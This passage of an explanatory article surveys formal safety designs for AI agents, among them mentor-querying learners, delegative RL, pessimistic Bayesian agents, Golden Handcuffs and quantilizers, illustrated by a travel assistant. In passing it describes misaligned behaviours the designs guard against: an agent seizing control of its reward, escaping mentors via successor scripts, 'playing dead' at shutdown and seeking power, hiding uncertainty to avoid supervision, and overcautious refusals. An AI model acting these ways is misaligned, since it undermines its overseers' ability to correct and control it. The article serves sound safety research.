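The 2026 version has the agent ask fewer questions and allows a little more risk, but its analysis is better overall. If the agent asked 100,000 questions and each input were a single number, the limit on regret would be about 0.0001 rather than 0.01. The improvement comes from using the fact that one of the candidate policies matches the mentor exactly. When the agent asks at random on one step in ten, using this fact lowers the limit on mistakes from about 100 to about 10.

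With ten numbers per input, neither version is of much use over a million steps. Under the 2025 version, the agent asks for help on 72% of them, and a regret of 0.52 would still allow a 40% chance of catastrophe even with a perfectly safe mentor. The share of steps on which the agent asks falls very slowly as T grows. Reaching 10% would take 10⁴² steps with the 2025 version and 10²² with the 2026 version. The factors left out make the limits weaker still. Over a million steps, the logarithm alone multiplies the regret by about 14.

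The random questions also come as often at the end of a run as at the beginning. To make the assistant ask less over time, one could use a standard trick that Plaut and colleagues mention, which is to restart the algorithm repeatedly, each time planning for twice as many steps. The regret from the separate runs adds up, so the total no longer approaches zero, but it can still be small. If the first run lasts a million steps and has a regret limit of 0.01, adding the limits for all later runs, however many there are, brings the total to only about 0.05.

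### Earning as much as the mentor

An assistant that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, for example because it books harmless but dull trips. The 2026 paper therefore adds an ordinary reward for doing the task well, in an environment where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is almost as large as possible.

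The proof proceeds by three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first method starts with any algorithm that predicts the mentor's choices well when it is given the right answer after every step. The new algorithm asks the mentor only on randomly chosen steps, an average of k out of T, and learns only from those answers. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by at most T/k. For example, asking on one step in ten can allow about ten times as many mistakes.

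The second adds the check for unfamiliar inputs, which turns an algorithm that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense will also earn almost as much reward as the mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chance of ending up in particular states. The guarantee then implies that the agent reaches each group of states about as often as the mentor would.

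The agent can lose reward by getting into worse situations than the mentor or by choosing worse actions in the same situation. An assistant that books flights for the wrong week loses reward in the first way, because every later hotel and dinner is also in the wrong week. Picking a noisy hotel in the right week is an example of the second. Because an early mistake can affect every later step, the limit on lost reward is roughly the limit on excess risk multiplied by T, the number of steps. For a million steps and inputs described by one number each, the limit on lost reward is about 31,600, or 3% of the maximum possible reward. With ten numbers per input, it is 53%.

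According to the paper, this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. However, the rates it establishes are too slow for practical use.

### A mentor who only has to be safe

The results so far guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a stronger guarantee, which compares the agent's reward with that of the best possible policy. The agent can call on an advisor, who takes one action on its behalf. The advisor must never take an action that destroys value in the long run, and in every state must have at least some minimum probability of taking the best action. A travel agent who never books anything disastrous but finds the best fare only one time in ten would qualify.

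The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them must be true. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe ones.
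3. If the advisor would never take it under one of the hypotheses, the agent lets the advisor act.
4. It updates its probabilities from what it sees and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent has two hypotheses about which action leads to Heaven and which leads to Hell. For either action, there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor goes to Heaven, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent never needs to ask about this again.

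Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small, calculated risks. Otherwise, it could keep asking for a very long time because of one far-fetched hypothesis. However, there is a small chance that the agent will drop the true hypothesis.

The number of questions stays low because the agent asks only when the answer is informative. With N equally likely hypotheses, there is a fixed amount of information to learn (ln N nats), and each answer provides at least a certain amount on average, which limits the number of questions. For a planning horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's rates give about 32 questions and a regret of about 31,600, ignoring all other factors. The 2026 paper's rates give the same regret when each input is a single number, but require about a thousand times as many questions.

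The other factors are large, however. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who picks the best action 10% of the time, they multiply the limit on regret by more than 80, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The limit then exceeds the total reward available unless the horizon is longer than about 46 million steps. The worst-case limit also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses, and ten is very few for an assistant that has to cover every user, airline and website it might encounter.

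Kosoy's condition on the advisor is weaker than in an earlier version, which required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice. But Kosoy admits in the post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the condition is still unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe. An agent meant to prevent disasters that people can't would need a different theorem. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a summary by the institute Kosoy was associated with, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate some catastrophes that its advisor could not handle alone. It also says that, under certain assumptions, the method stops anyone from tampering with the agent's reward or the advice it receives.

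### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be asleep or have too many agents to look after. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't ask for help but can always abstain for a reward of 0. It can also follow a policy it learned earlier, which works well in familiar cases. The policy's reward is at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit and grows gradually as inputs become less familiar.

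Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that caution has limits. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, the agent can't check whether its policy still works unless it risks a disaster, so it may abstain forever and miss an available reward.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar cases and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the inputs into small cells and keeps acting in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. The agent therefore learns from its own mistakes, but only those of limited size. For a run of a million steps, the boundary is at a distance of about 14, so no single mistake loses much more than 14L in reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent loses about 10,000 units of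 reward inside the boundary when each input is one number and 316,000 when each input is ten numbers, plus whatever reward it misses by abstaining outside.

This does not solve Heaven or Hell, in which the agent has no safe third option. A travel assistant often has one, since it can leave an offer alone, but abstaining does harm when the user is stranded at an airport. The model's mistakes are also irreparable only in a limited sense. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any single loss becomes unimportant if the agent runs for long enough, whereas a user who has lost her savings may never recover them.

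### Whether a real assistant could meet the assumptions

The theorems that give the agent a mentor assume that the mentor behaves the same way however often the agent asks. In Anthropic's study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked, which suggests that a user's behavior would change as she tired. If she becomes careless, the standard the assistant has to meet also falls. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

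The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut suggests that an agent should do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. Plaut also accepts that a system with its own goals would probably hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, and sees asking for help as a behavior to train in rather than a way to catch such a system later.

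Measuring similarity may be harder than finding a good mentor. The agent doesn't need to know L or the right way to describe inputs, but it needs exact distances between them. Two fares can have nearly identical descriptions except that one is non-refundable. If the assistant measures similarity by how many words they share, it will treat the non-refundable fare as familiar and buy it without asking, whereas the right measure would place the two far apart. Plaut calls the requirement for perfect distances unrealistic. In experiments with the video game CoinRun, several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

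Even a perfect measure can't account for what the assistant doesn't see. If the cousin has called to say that the wedding is now in Porto, a request for a hotel in Lisbon may look exactly like one the mentor approved last month. The 2026 proof excludes such cases by assuming that the agent observes the complete state of the environment.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. At every step, the 2025 algorithm has to go through its whole list of candidate policies, which can have up to (41/ε)^d entries, where d is the VC dimension and ε is a precision setting. For a million steps and one number per input, ε is 0.0001, so the list can have up to 410,000 entries if d is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ if d is 10. Plaut and colleagues hope to avoid this with other researchers' techniques for ordinary online learning. Kosoy's agent has no such list, but it has to update the probability of every hypothesis,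 which is practical only if there are few of them.

The agent learns slowly partly because it starts with no knowledge. If it distinguishes ten levels of each feature, it needs ten answers to cover every kind of situation when there is one feature, and ten billion when there are ten. The 2026 paper suggests giving the agent existing examples at the start, so that it needs fewer answers from the mentor. For example, a travel assistant could start with its user's past bookings and ask only about trips unlike any she has taken.

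## Can an AI be made wary of what has never happened before?

An assistant that asks only about unfamiliar trips needs to tell how unfamiliar a trip is. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, which don't use Bayesian beliefs, need exact distances between situations. A Bayesian agent doesn't need them if it considers enough world models. Some of those models will fit everything that has happened so far but predict disaster after a step nobody has taken, and ordinary experience can't rule them out. An agent that gives such models enough weight will avoid the step or leave it to its mentor.

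### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Before it acts, it selects the world models it currently considers most probable, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then calculates what each policy would earn under each of these models and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

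Suppose the travel assistant finds a booking site it has never used, with fares well below those on the usual site. It has three world models:

| World model | Probability | Value of the usual site | Value of the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount is real | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The tickets are valid but carry hidden fees | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Thieves run the site and will empty the account | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

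An agent that maximised expected reward would value the new site at 0.87 and use it. If β is 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, whose probabilities add up to 0.98, and ignores the third. The worst case for the new site is then 0.75, which is better than 0.7 for the usual site, so the agent uses the new one. If β is 0.99, the agent has to keep all three models. The worst case for the new site falls to 0, so the agent stays with the usual site.

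A model's probability therefore affects only whether the agent keeps it. Once the model with the thieves is in the set, it counts as much at 2% as the honest discount does at 90%. Evidence can remove it. If the user buys a ticket on the new site and nobody steals her money, the thieves model drops out, and the other two rise to about 92% and 8%. The worst case is then 0.75 even with β at 0.99, and the assistant starts using the site.

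### When the agent turns to its mentor

The pessimistic agent would never try the new site first, so it needs a mentor who sometimes does. At each step, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of its mentor, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

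Suppose β is 0.99, the assistant is sure its user would try the new site, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With the honest model, the user would earn 0.2 more than the assistant's 0.7, and there is a 10% chance that the margin is smaller than this difference. With the hidden-fees model, the difference is 0.05 and the chance is 2.5%. With the thieves, handing over gains nothing. Overall, there is about a 9% chance that the assistant hands over.

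The agent also hands over control whenever its best worst-case value is 0, meaning that every policy ends in lasting ruin under at least one model the agent has kept. Cohen and Hutter require the real rewards to stay above some small positive number, so that the agent eventually stops expecting ruin from familiar actions.

They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's and the chance that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. Neither result includes a rate of convergence, so the agent may need a very long time. Both also require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses.

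The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0.5. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter expect something similar with human mentors, though their argument for this is informal. A 99% pessimistic agent can still exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and they think people very often miss such patterns.

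### Why experience never clears an untried step

The main safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w.

Here w is the prior probability of the world model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. According to Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, the result means that a pessimistic enough agent will probably avoid causing any new event that its mentor would never cause.

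Suppose the event is the assistant moving more than half of its user's savings. Until this happens, the true model and the "ruin" model make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. A run of misleading evidence could make both look unlikely, but the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the ruin model will therefore probably stay in the set for the agent's whole life. Any policy that moves the savings next then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, its mentor decides.

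Designers set limits on computing time and memory, and the agent considers every world model within those limits. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognise within a somewhat tighter time limit, even if the designers can't describe the event.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic, though. If w is one in a million and the designers want the probability of causing the event to be at most 1%, β has to be 99.999999%. The agent can then ignore only models whose combined probability is less than one in 100 million. At first, almost every plan would probably end badly under at least one of the remaining models, and the agent would pass nearly every decision to its user.

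Delayed harm is harder to cover because, in the theorem, an event happens when an action completes it. "The assistant has just taken a step that will probably leave the rent unpaid" counts as an event, but a program has to predict the future to recognise it, and that may take more computation than the limits allow.

A corollary addresses the worry that an agent might do something drastic as a means to an end. With the same high probability, any plan that includes the unprecedented event brings no reward after that event in the agent's worst case. An assistant that has never switched off the bank's fraud alerts would therefore see no use in doing so, even if it made later payments easier.

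Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning, again informally, to an agent that could seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in a score for each piece of work. The agent's past experience fits equally well with reward depending on the operator's satisfaction or on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent might benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from doing so, because the operator would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say the argument needs more rigour before anyone relies on it.

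### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen propose a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. It maximises expected reward in the ordinary way, but its designers give it a prior that exaggerates how bad things can get. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes a new scheme could improve them only slightly but could make them far worse.

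The agent constantly predicts the value of the best plan available to it. This value is a weighted average of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If the predicted value is −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Real rewards are never negative, so the prediction can fall that low only if the agent assigns some probability to disaster.

Let q be the probability it gives to a disaster in which every reward from now on is −L. If there is no disaster, the value is at most 1. The predicted value is therefore at most

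(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

This is −1 or less whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, the agent defers to the mentor when it believes the chance of lasting disaster is at least 0.2%. An agent that expects less than 1 from ordinary life defers at a lower probability, and if it expects 0, just over 0.1% is enough.

On the new booking site, the thieves would now bring −999 at every step. The site's expected value drops from 0.87 to about −19, because 0.02 × 999 outweighs everything else. The assistant can avoid the site without its mentor's help, since the usual site is still worth 0.7. It hands over to the mentor when every option risks disaster, for example when the bank has frozen the account for the first time and the assistant has no experience of what follows.

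The agent can have several mentors, either people or trusted AI policies. It also hands control to one of them at random times to learn from them, and does so less and less often.

### Measuring novelty by the length of a description

Every situation is new in some respect. No earlier booking was for this cousin's wedding on this date, for example, and an agent that treated each such difference as a warning would never act. Golden Handcuffs distinguishes significant novelties from trivial ones by the length of the shortest computer program that can identify each one.

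A short program can describe an event that has never happened before, such as the first payment above €10,000. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an action that is likely to send an email to the White House. A more detailed description, such as "the first payment on a rainy Tuesday to a hotel with 43 rooms", takes a longer program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the agent's prior. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

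Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel the present moment is using programs that read the agent's history as it unfolds and stop at exactly this point. The moment is highly novel if a short program can do this. For every such program, the prior contains a world that runs normally until the program stops and then gives a reward of −L forever. When many short programs stop now, or one very short one does, these worlds are together probable enough to make the agent defer to its mentor. At an ordinary moment, only long programs stop, and their worlds hardly affect the predicted value.

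Oddly, this measure may lead the agent to hand over at a round-numbered step when nothing unusual has happened, because "the millionth step" is a shorter description than "step 837,291".

The safety theorem says that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent never causes an event until one of its mentors has caused it. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event. C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on the event or on L. Cohen and Hutter's agent only *probably* avoids a new event, whereas this guarantee has no exceptions.

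With L at the minimum, a single precedent from a mentor may be enough for the agent to cause the event itself. If L is a thousand times the minimum, mentors have to cause the event at least 36 times before the agent does. A user who once moved half her savings would not then give the assistant permission to do the same.

The guarantee depends on the complexity of the event but not on that of the world, while Cohen and Hutter's depends on both. If each bit halves a world model's prior probability, their guarantee requires 1 − β to be smaller than about 10^−331 for an event of 100 bits in a world of 1,000 bits. They point out that if the mentor took every action for a long initial period, the true model would have a much higher probability by the time the agent began to act, and β would not have to be so extreme.

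### The price of a larger L

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share of the total shrinks towards zero. The 2020 results did not establish how quickly this happens.

The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it ignores any lasting damage the agent has already done. Only the safety theorem guards against such damage.

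The theorem is also very weak for any realistic number of steps. Its upper bound on the agent's shortfall after T steps includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). When L is 999, this term alone is larger than the worst possible shortfall until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰, which would take nearly seven trillion years at one step per second. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

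Learning from mentors takes up a lot of the mentors' time. At step t, an agent that is in control hands over to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then stays in charge for a period that slowly lengthens as t grows. If the discount factor is 0.9, mentors are in control because of these handovers a little over half the time around step 1,000, about 19% around step one million and about 3% around step one billion. A more patient agent, which gives more weight to later rewards, needs longer demonstrations.

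Handovers for safety are a separate matter. Their expected number over the agent's entire life is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/p),

where γ is the discount factor and p is the prior probability of the true environment. The number is finite because each time the agent fears a disaster that fails to arrive, the models behind the fear lose probability, and they have only so much to lose.

Designers would like L to be large in the safety theorem and small in this limit. The table shows the L needed to rule out events of different lengths if γ is 0.9 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe. It leaves out the constant 2^C, which multiplies the second and fourth columns and divides the third.

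| Bits needed to describe the event | Smallest L that rules it out | Believed chance of disaster that brings in a mentor | Limit on safety handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.2% | 7 million |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 in a million | 7 billion |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 2 in 10³⁰ | 9 × 10³³ |

One hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. A program to recognise the loss of someone's savings would almost certainly be longer, because it would have to specify what savings are and which records show them. Ruling out even a 100-bit event takes an L above 10³⁰ times the constant. The limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so it becomes too large to matter in practice. Even in the first row, an assistant that made ten decisions a day could hand over every one for 1,900 years without exceeding the limit.

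These are upper limits, and the agent may hand over far less often. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of L makes the agent both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks, but that theory is still needed to predict whether good results will hold in new conditions.

The limit also doesn't determine when the handovers will come. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that simple unprecedented events keep occurring for an extraordinarily long time. The simplest one still to come gets more complex as the agent gets older, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. A travel assistant might go for years without a safety handover and then urgently need to hand over to its user,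 so she could never safely stop being available.

### Good surprises and unsafe mentors

The agent can't tell a good novelty from a bad one. If a new night train would get the user to Lisbon more cheaply than any flight, the assistant may have to wait until she has booked one herself. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that the agent can't take some harmless actions. If an achievement has a short description and no mentor can manage it, the agent can't either. This matters most for tasks where people hope for more than human ability, such as finding a cure that no doctor has found.

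They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that these are safe. That moves the problem to the mentor, because an AI mentor that could safely find the cure would already be most of what the designers wanted.

The safety theorem also does not protect against a mentor's own mistakes, such as a tired user approving a fraudulent payment. Mentors have to take over in situations they did not create. A careful travel agent who would never make a disastrous booking might still do badly when asked to take over someone else's plan halfway through. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study how realistic it is to expect a mentor to act safely in that position.

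On the other hand, the mentor's task is easier than that of a supervisor who watches an AI and blocks dangerous actions. A mentor who takes over only has to know one safe thing to do, while a supervisor has to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to see where a complicated sequence of actions leads, even if they would never stumble into such a sequence themselves.

### Successors without the safeguard

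The agent might build another AI that has no Golden Handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but still have no power over the new one. Ebtekar and Cohen call this an unsolved problem and list preventing it as a goal for future work.

The safety theorem offers some protection. If building a successor is an unprecedented event with a short enough description, the agent won't be the first to do it. But the steps may be familiar. Suppose the user often writes small scripts to watch fares, and the assistant writes one that can also book as soon as the price drops. The script is useful and similar to earlier ones, but it never predicts a disaster or hands a decision over to anyone.

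The agent could escape its mentors without trying to. It plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no reason to prevent a handover, but it also has no reason to make sure that a script allows one.

Planning in this way has caused trouble in other designs. Ebtekar and Cohen discuss an agent that people can shut down with a button and that plans as if the button did nothing. Such an agent has no motive to guard the button, but if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and will scrap it for parts if it doesn't, it may "play dead" when they press it. This leaves it open to losing reward, so it may look for ways to protect itself, for instance by persuading people or gaining power. Ebtekar and Cohen expect, but do not prove, that Golden Handcuffs will be more robust, because a drop in the agent's predicted value triggers the handover, and the mentor can then redirect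 the agent or shut it down.

### Versions that a computer can run

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly. Its prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, and no program can determine in general whether another program will ever stop. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by limiting the time and memory of the world models, but their agent is still far too slow for all but very simple environments, so researchers have looked for approximations.

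One team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, built a small version with Cohen as its adviser. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an agent that keeps a range of estimates of what each action is worth and judges the action by an estimate near the low end. The team tested it on a grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off meant a reward of 0 forever. The agent never fell. It gradually stopped asking its mentor, which moved safely but at random, and eventually outperformed it. The grid has few enough squares for an agent to learn about each one separately, which is impossible with a user's mail.

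Other researchers have applied pessimism to language models. In training, a second network called a reward model often stands in for human raters, and the language model can learn to fool it too. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the answers that a policy picks for their high scores, while still fitting its training data. Ebtekar and Cohen cite this as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks. According to the paper, too much pessimism makes the reward model underrate good policies, so that training excludes them.

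*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose settings are random and fixed. The predictions are good for familiar inputs and poor for unfamiliar ones. Researchers first used the prediction error to make agents curious about new things, but this paper uses it as a reason for caution. It proves that this improves the choice of answers in a simplified model, which it describes as an aid to intuition and not a realistic picture of language. *Learning to Be Cautious* presents an algorithm that learns by itself to act cautiously in a series of tasks where the cautious choice becomes less and less obvious.

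None of these systems has the original guarantee, which holds only if the agent considers every relevant way things could go wrong. Designers could train a handful of different networks and have the agent act on the most pessimistic one, but all of them might overlook the same danger. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues discuss such an ensemble as a way to approximate a pessimistic imitator. They are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

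Cohen suggests searching for the dangerous possibility directly. *Safety cases for pessimism* outlines a design in which an adversary tries to learn a world model that gives the agent as little reward as possible. The model must still explain past observations almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside this simulated world. If people have punished every lie they caught, the adversary can construct a world in which every lie is punished, including lies that no human would notice. The agent can try subtle lies there and learn to avoid them before it has a chance to tell one outside the simulation. Cohen reports no experiment with this design, and its safety would depend on how good the adversary is at finding bad worlds.

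An adversary with too much freedom could make any action look dangerous. Cohen's example is a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A travel assistant trained in such a world would refuse a safe crossing. One answer is to favour simple world models, so that the adversary can't use such an elaborate one. Another is to make the agent pessimistic about only a few questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. Designers could also leave the agent as it is and put the caution in a separate predictor that can veto its actions.

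Cohen argues that if pessimism still makes the agent too cautious, the result is a "graceful failure" rather than a catastrophic one. This is true of an assistant that won't book a ferry in January for a trip in May, but less true of one that fails to act when its user needs the last ferry of the day and it is about to leave.

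## How far can an AI depart from what its user would have done?

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new that could end badly. Designers can also limit how far the AI departs from what the user would have done. With a very tight limit, the AI only copies her, mistakes included, while a loose limit lets it do things she would never have done.

### Serving the user's short-term wishes

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an agent "act-based" if it serves its user's short-term preferences and leaves long-term goals to her. It might do what she would do in its place, what she would approve of, or what helps with her current plans. An act-based travel assistant would try to predict what she would think of a particular booking rather than which trips would make her life go best.

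In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that a rough understanding of people is enough to avoid the worst acts. An AI needs to know very little about its user to predict that she would not approve of it killing her. An assistant can misjudge its user's taste in hotels and still know that she wouldn't want it to spend all her savings on one. Christiano also expects that many mistaken models of the user would still imply that the AI should ask her what to do and not manipulate her. Her answers would then correct the remaining mistakes.

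This assumes that the AI's mistakes are small enough for it to keep asking, and that it doesn't search so hard that it finds the few cases its model gets badly wrong. An assistant that compares a million itineraries and takes the one with the highest predicted approval may well pick one whose approval it has overestimated.

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano describes this as their main drawback and part of why they are robust. The user must be able to judge what the AI proposes, though she may take days over a decision that the AI makes in seconds, and other people or other act-based agents can help her. It is also unclear which preferences count as short-term. A chess player may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game and to earn people's respect, and Christiano doesn't know how far along this list an AI could go before small errors became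 dangerous.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard an AI searches. Her "quantilizer", which MIRI summarised in a post that year, picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions that a baseline policy might take. If q is 0.1 and the baseline is a model of how the user books trips, a travel assistant could work roughly as follows:

1. It generates 100 trips that the user might have booked, with likelier trips appearing more often.
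2. It scores each trip on the stated objective, such as price and arrival time.
3. It keeps the ten best and picks one of them at random.

Let b(a) be the probability that the baseline policy takes action a. The quantilizer takes each action it keeps with probability b(a)/q and never takes the others, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

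expected harm ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

Suppose q is 0.01 and the user's own choice would cause some disaster one time in a million. The quantilizer's choice would then cause it at most one time in 10,000, even if the designers don't know what the disaster is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

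*When to use quantilization* explains why no other method has a better guarantee. If a method makes some action 1,000 times more likely than the baseline does, and all the hidden harm comes from that action, the expected harm also rises 1,000-fold. The guarantee therefore depends on the largest factor by which the method raises any action's probability. For a given limit on that factor, an agent gets the highest score by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

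The best value of q depends on how much there is to gain. Suppose the trips the user might book have scores spread evenly between 0 and 10, and her choices do hidden harm of 0.05 on average.

| q | Average score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the user) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than half a point to the score and 4.5 to the possible harm.

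The bound is useful only for harms that the user causes much less often than q. If she forgets travel insurance on 1% of her trips and the assistant picks from the cheapest 1%, all the trips it picks from may lack insurance. The bound also covers only hidden harms. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the action that brings the benefit.

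### Many choices in a row

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. If the limit on the risk is one in 10,000 for each choice, the limits for 10,000 choices add up to 1, which puts no limit on the total risk. Even if the limit holds for each choice regardless of what happened before, the total risk could be as high as 63%, compared with about 1% if the user made the same number of choices.

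Harms that take several steps are a more serious problem. Suppose the user would lose her savings only if she opened her savings account, broke a fixed-term deposit and sent the money abroad, in that order. If each step has a 1% chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately can raise the chance of each to 100%, so it could lose her savings in three choices.

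If the assistant chose a whole plan at once, the chance of this sequence would be at most one in 10,000, however many steps the plan had. But the assistant would then have little room to improve on the user. With q = 0.01, it could insist on the better of two equally likely options six times, since (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6%, but not seven times. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in environments with a finite number of states, and shows that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently.

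### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy has also proposed the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI must not leave things worse, as the user would judge them, than if the user had handled them alone.

In the formal version, the AI considers many possible worlds, which may differ in their facts and in what the user wants. In each world, V_user is the expected result if the user acts alone, and V_AI is the expected result if the AI is involved. The principle requires that, whenever the comparison takes place,

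average of max(V_user − V_AI, 0) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number. Gains in one world therefore can't make up for losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and a plan would make the user better off by 10 in one and worse off by 2 in the other. The average gain is 4, but the average shortfall is 1, so the principle forbids the plan if ε is below 1.

An AI that always hands control to its user meets the standard but doesn't help her. To do better, Kosoy combines quantilization with a version of delegative reinforcement learning in which the user and the AI share one keyboard. While the user works on a task, she repeatedly forecasts how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by various times if she continues alone. The AI learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards.

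The AI shouldn't simply do whatever makes the forecasts rise. If it got the user to eat a cannabis brownie, she might become more optimistic and less likely to succeed. Kosoy's method therefore limits how far the AI can move from her usual behaviour over a short period, such as an hour:

1. The user reports a 1% chance of failing within the hour. Kosoy counts any corruption of her reports as failure, so her own behaviour would lead to that at most 1% of the time.
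2. The AI generates five courses of action that she might take and predicts the forecast she would make after each.
3. It selects the one with the most favourable forecast. The chance that any of the five leads to failure is at most 5%.
4. It goes ahead only if the expected improvement outweighs this risk, and otherwise lets her act.
5. At the end of the hour, it starts again from her new forecast.

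Suppose the user thinks she has a 30% chance of getting her whole family to Lisbon in time. If the AI's plan would raise this to 40%, going ahead gives her at least a 38% chance (0.95 × 40%), so the plan is worthwhile. If the plan would raise it only to 31%, her chance could be as low as 29.5%, and the AI should let her handle the task herself.

The periods have to be short because people mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at. This user has a 70% chance of failing eventually. Five times 70% is more than 100%, so the same reasoning applied to the whole task would rule nothing out. Most of the plans that seemed to end in success might actually end in a corrupted report.

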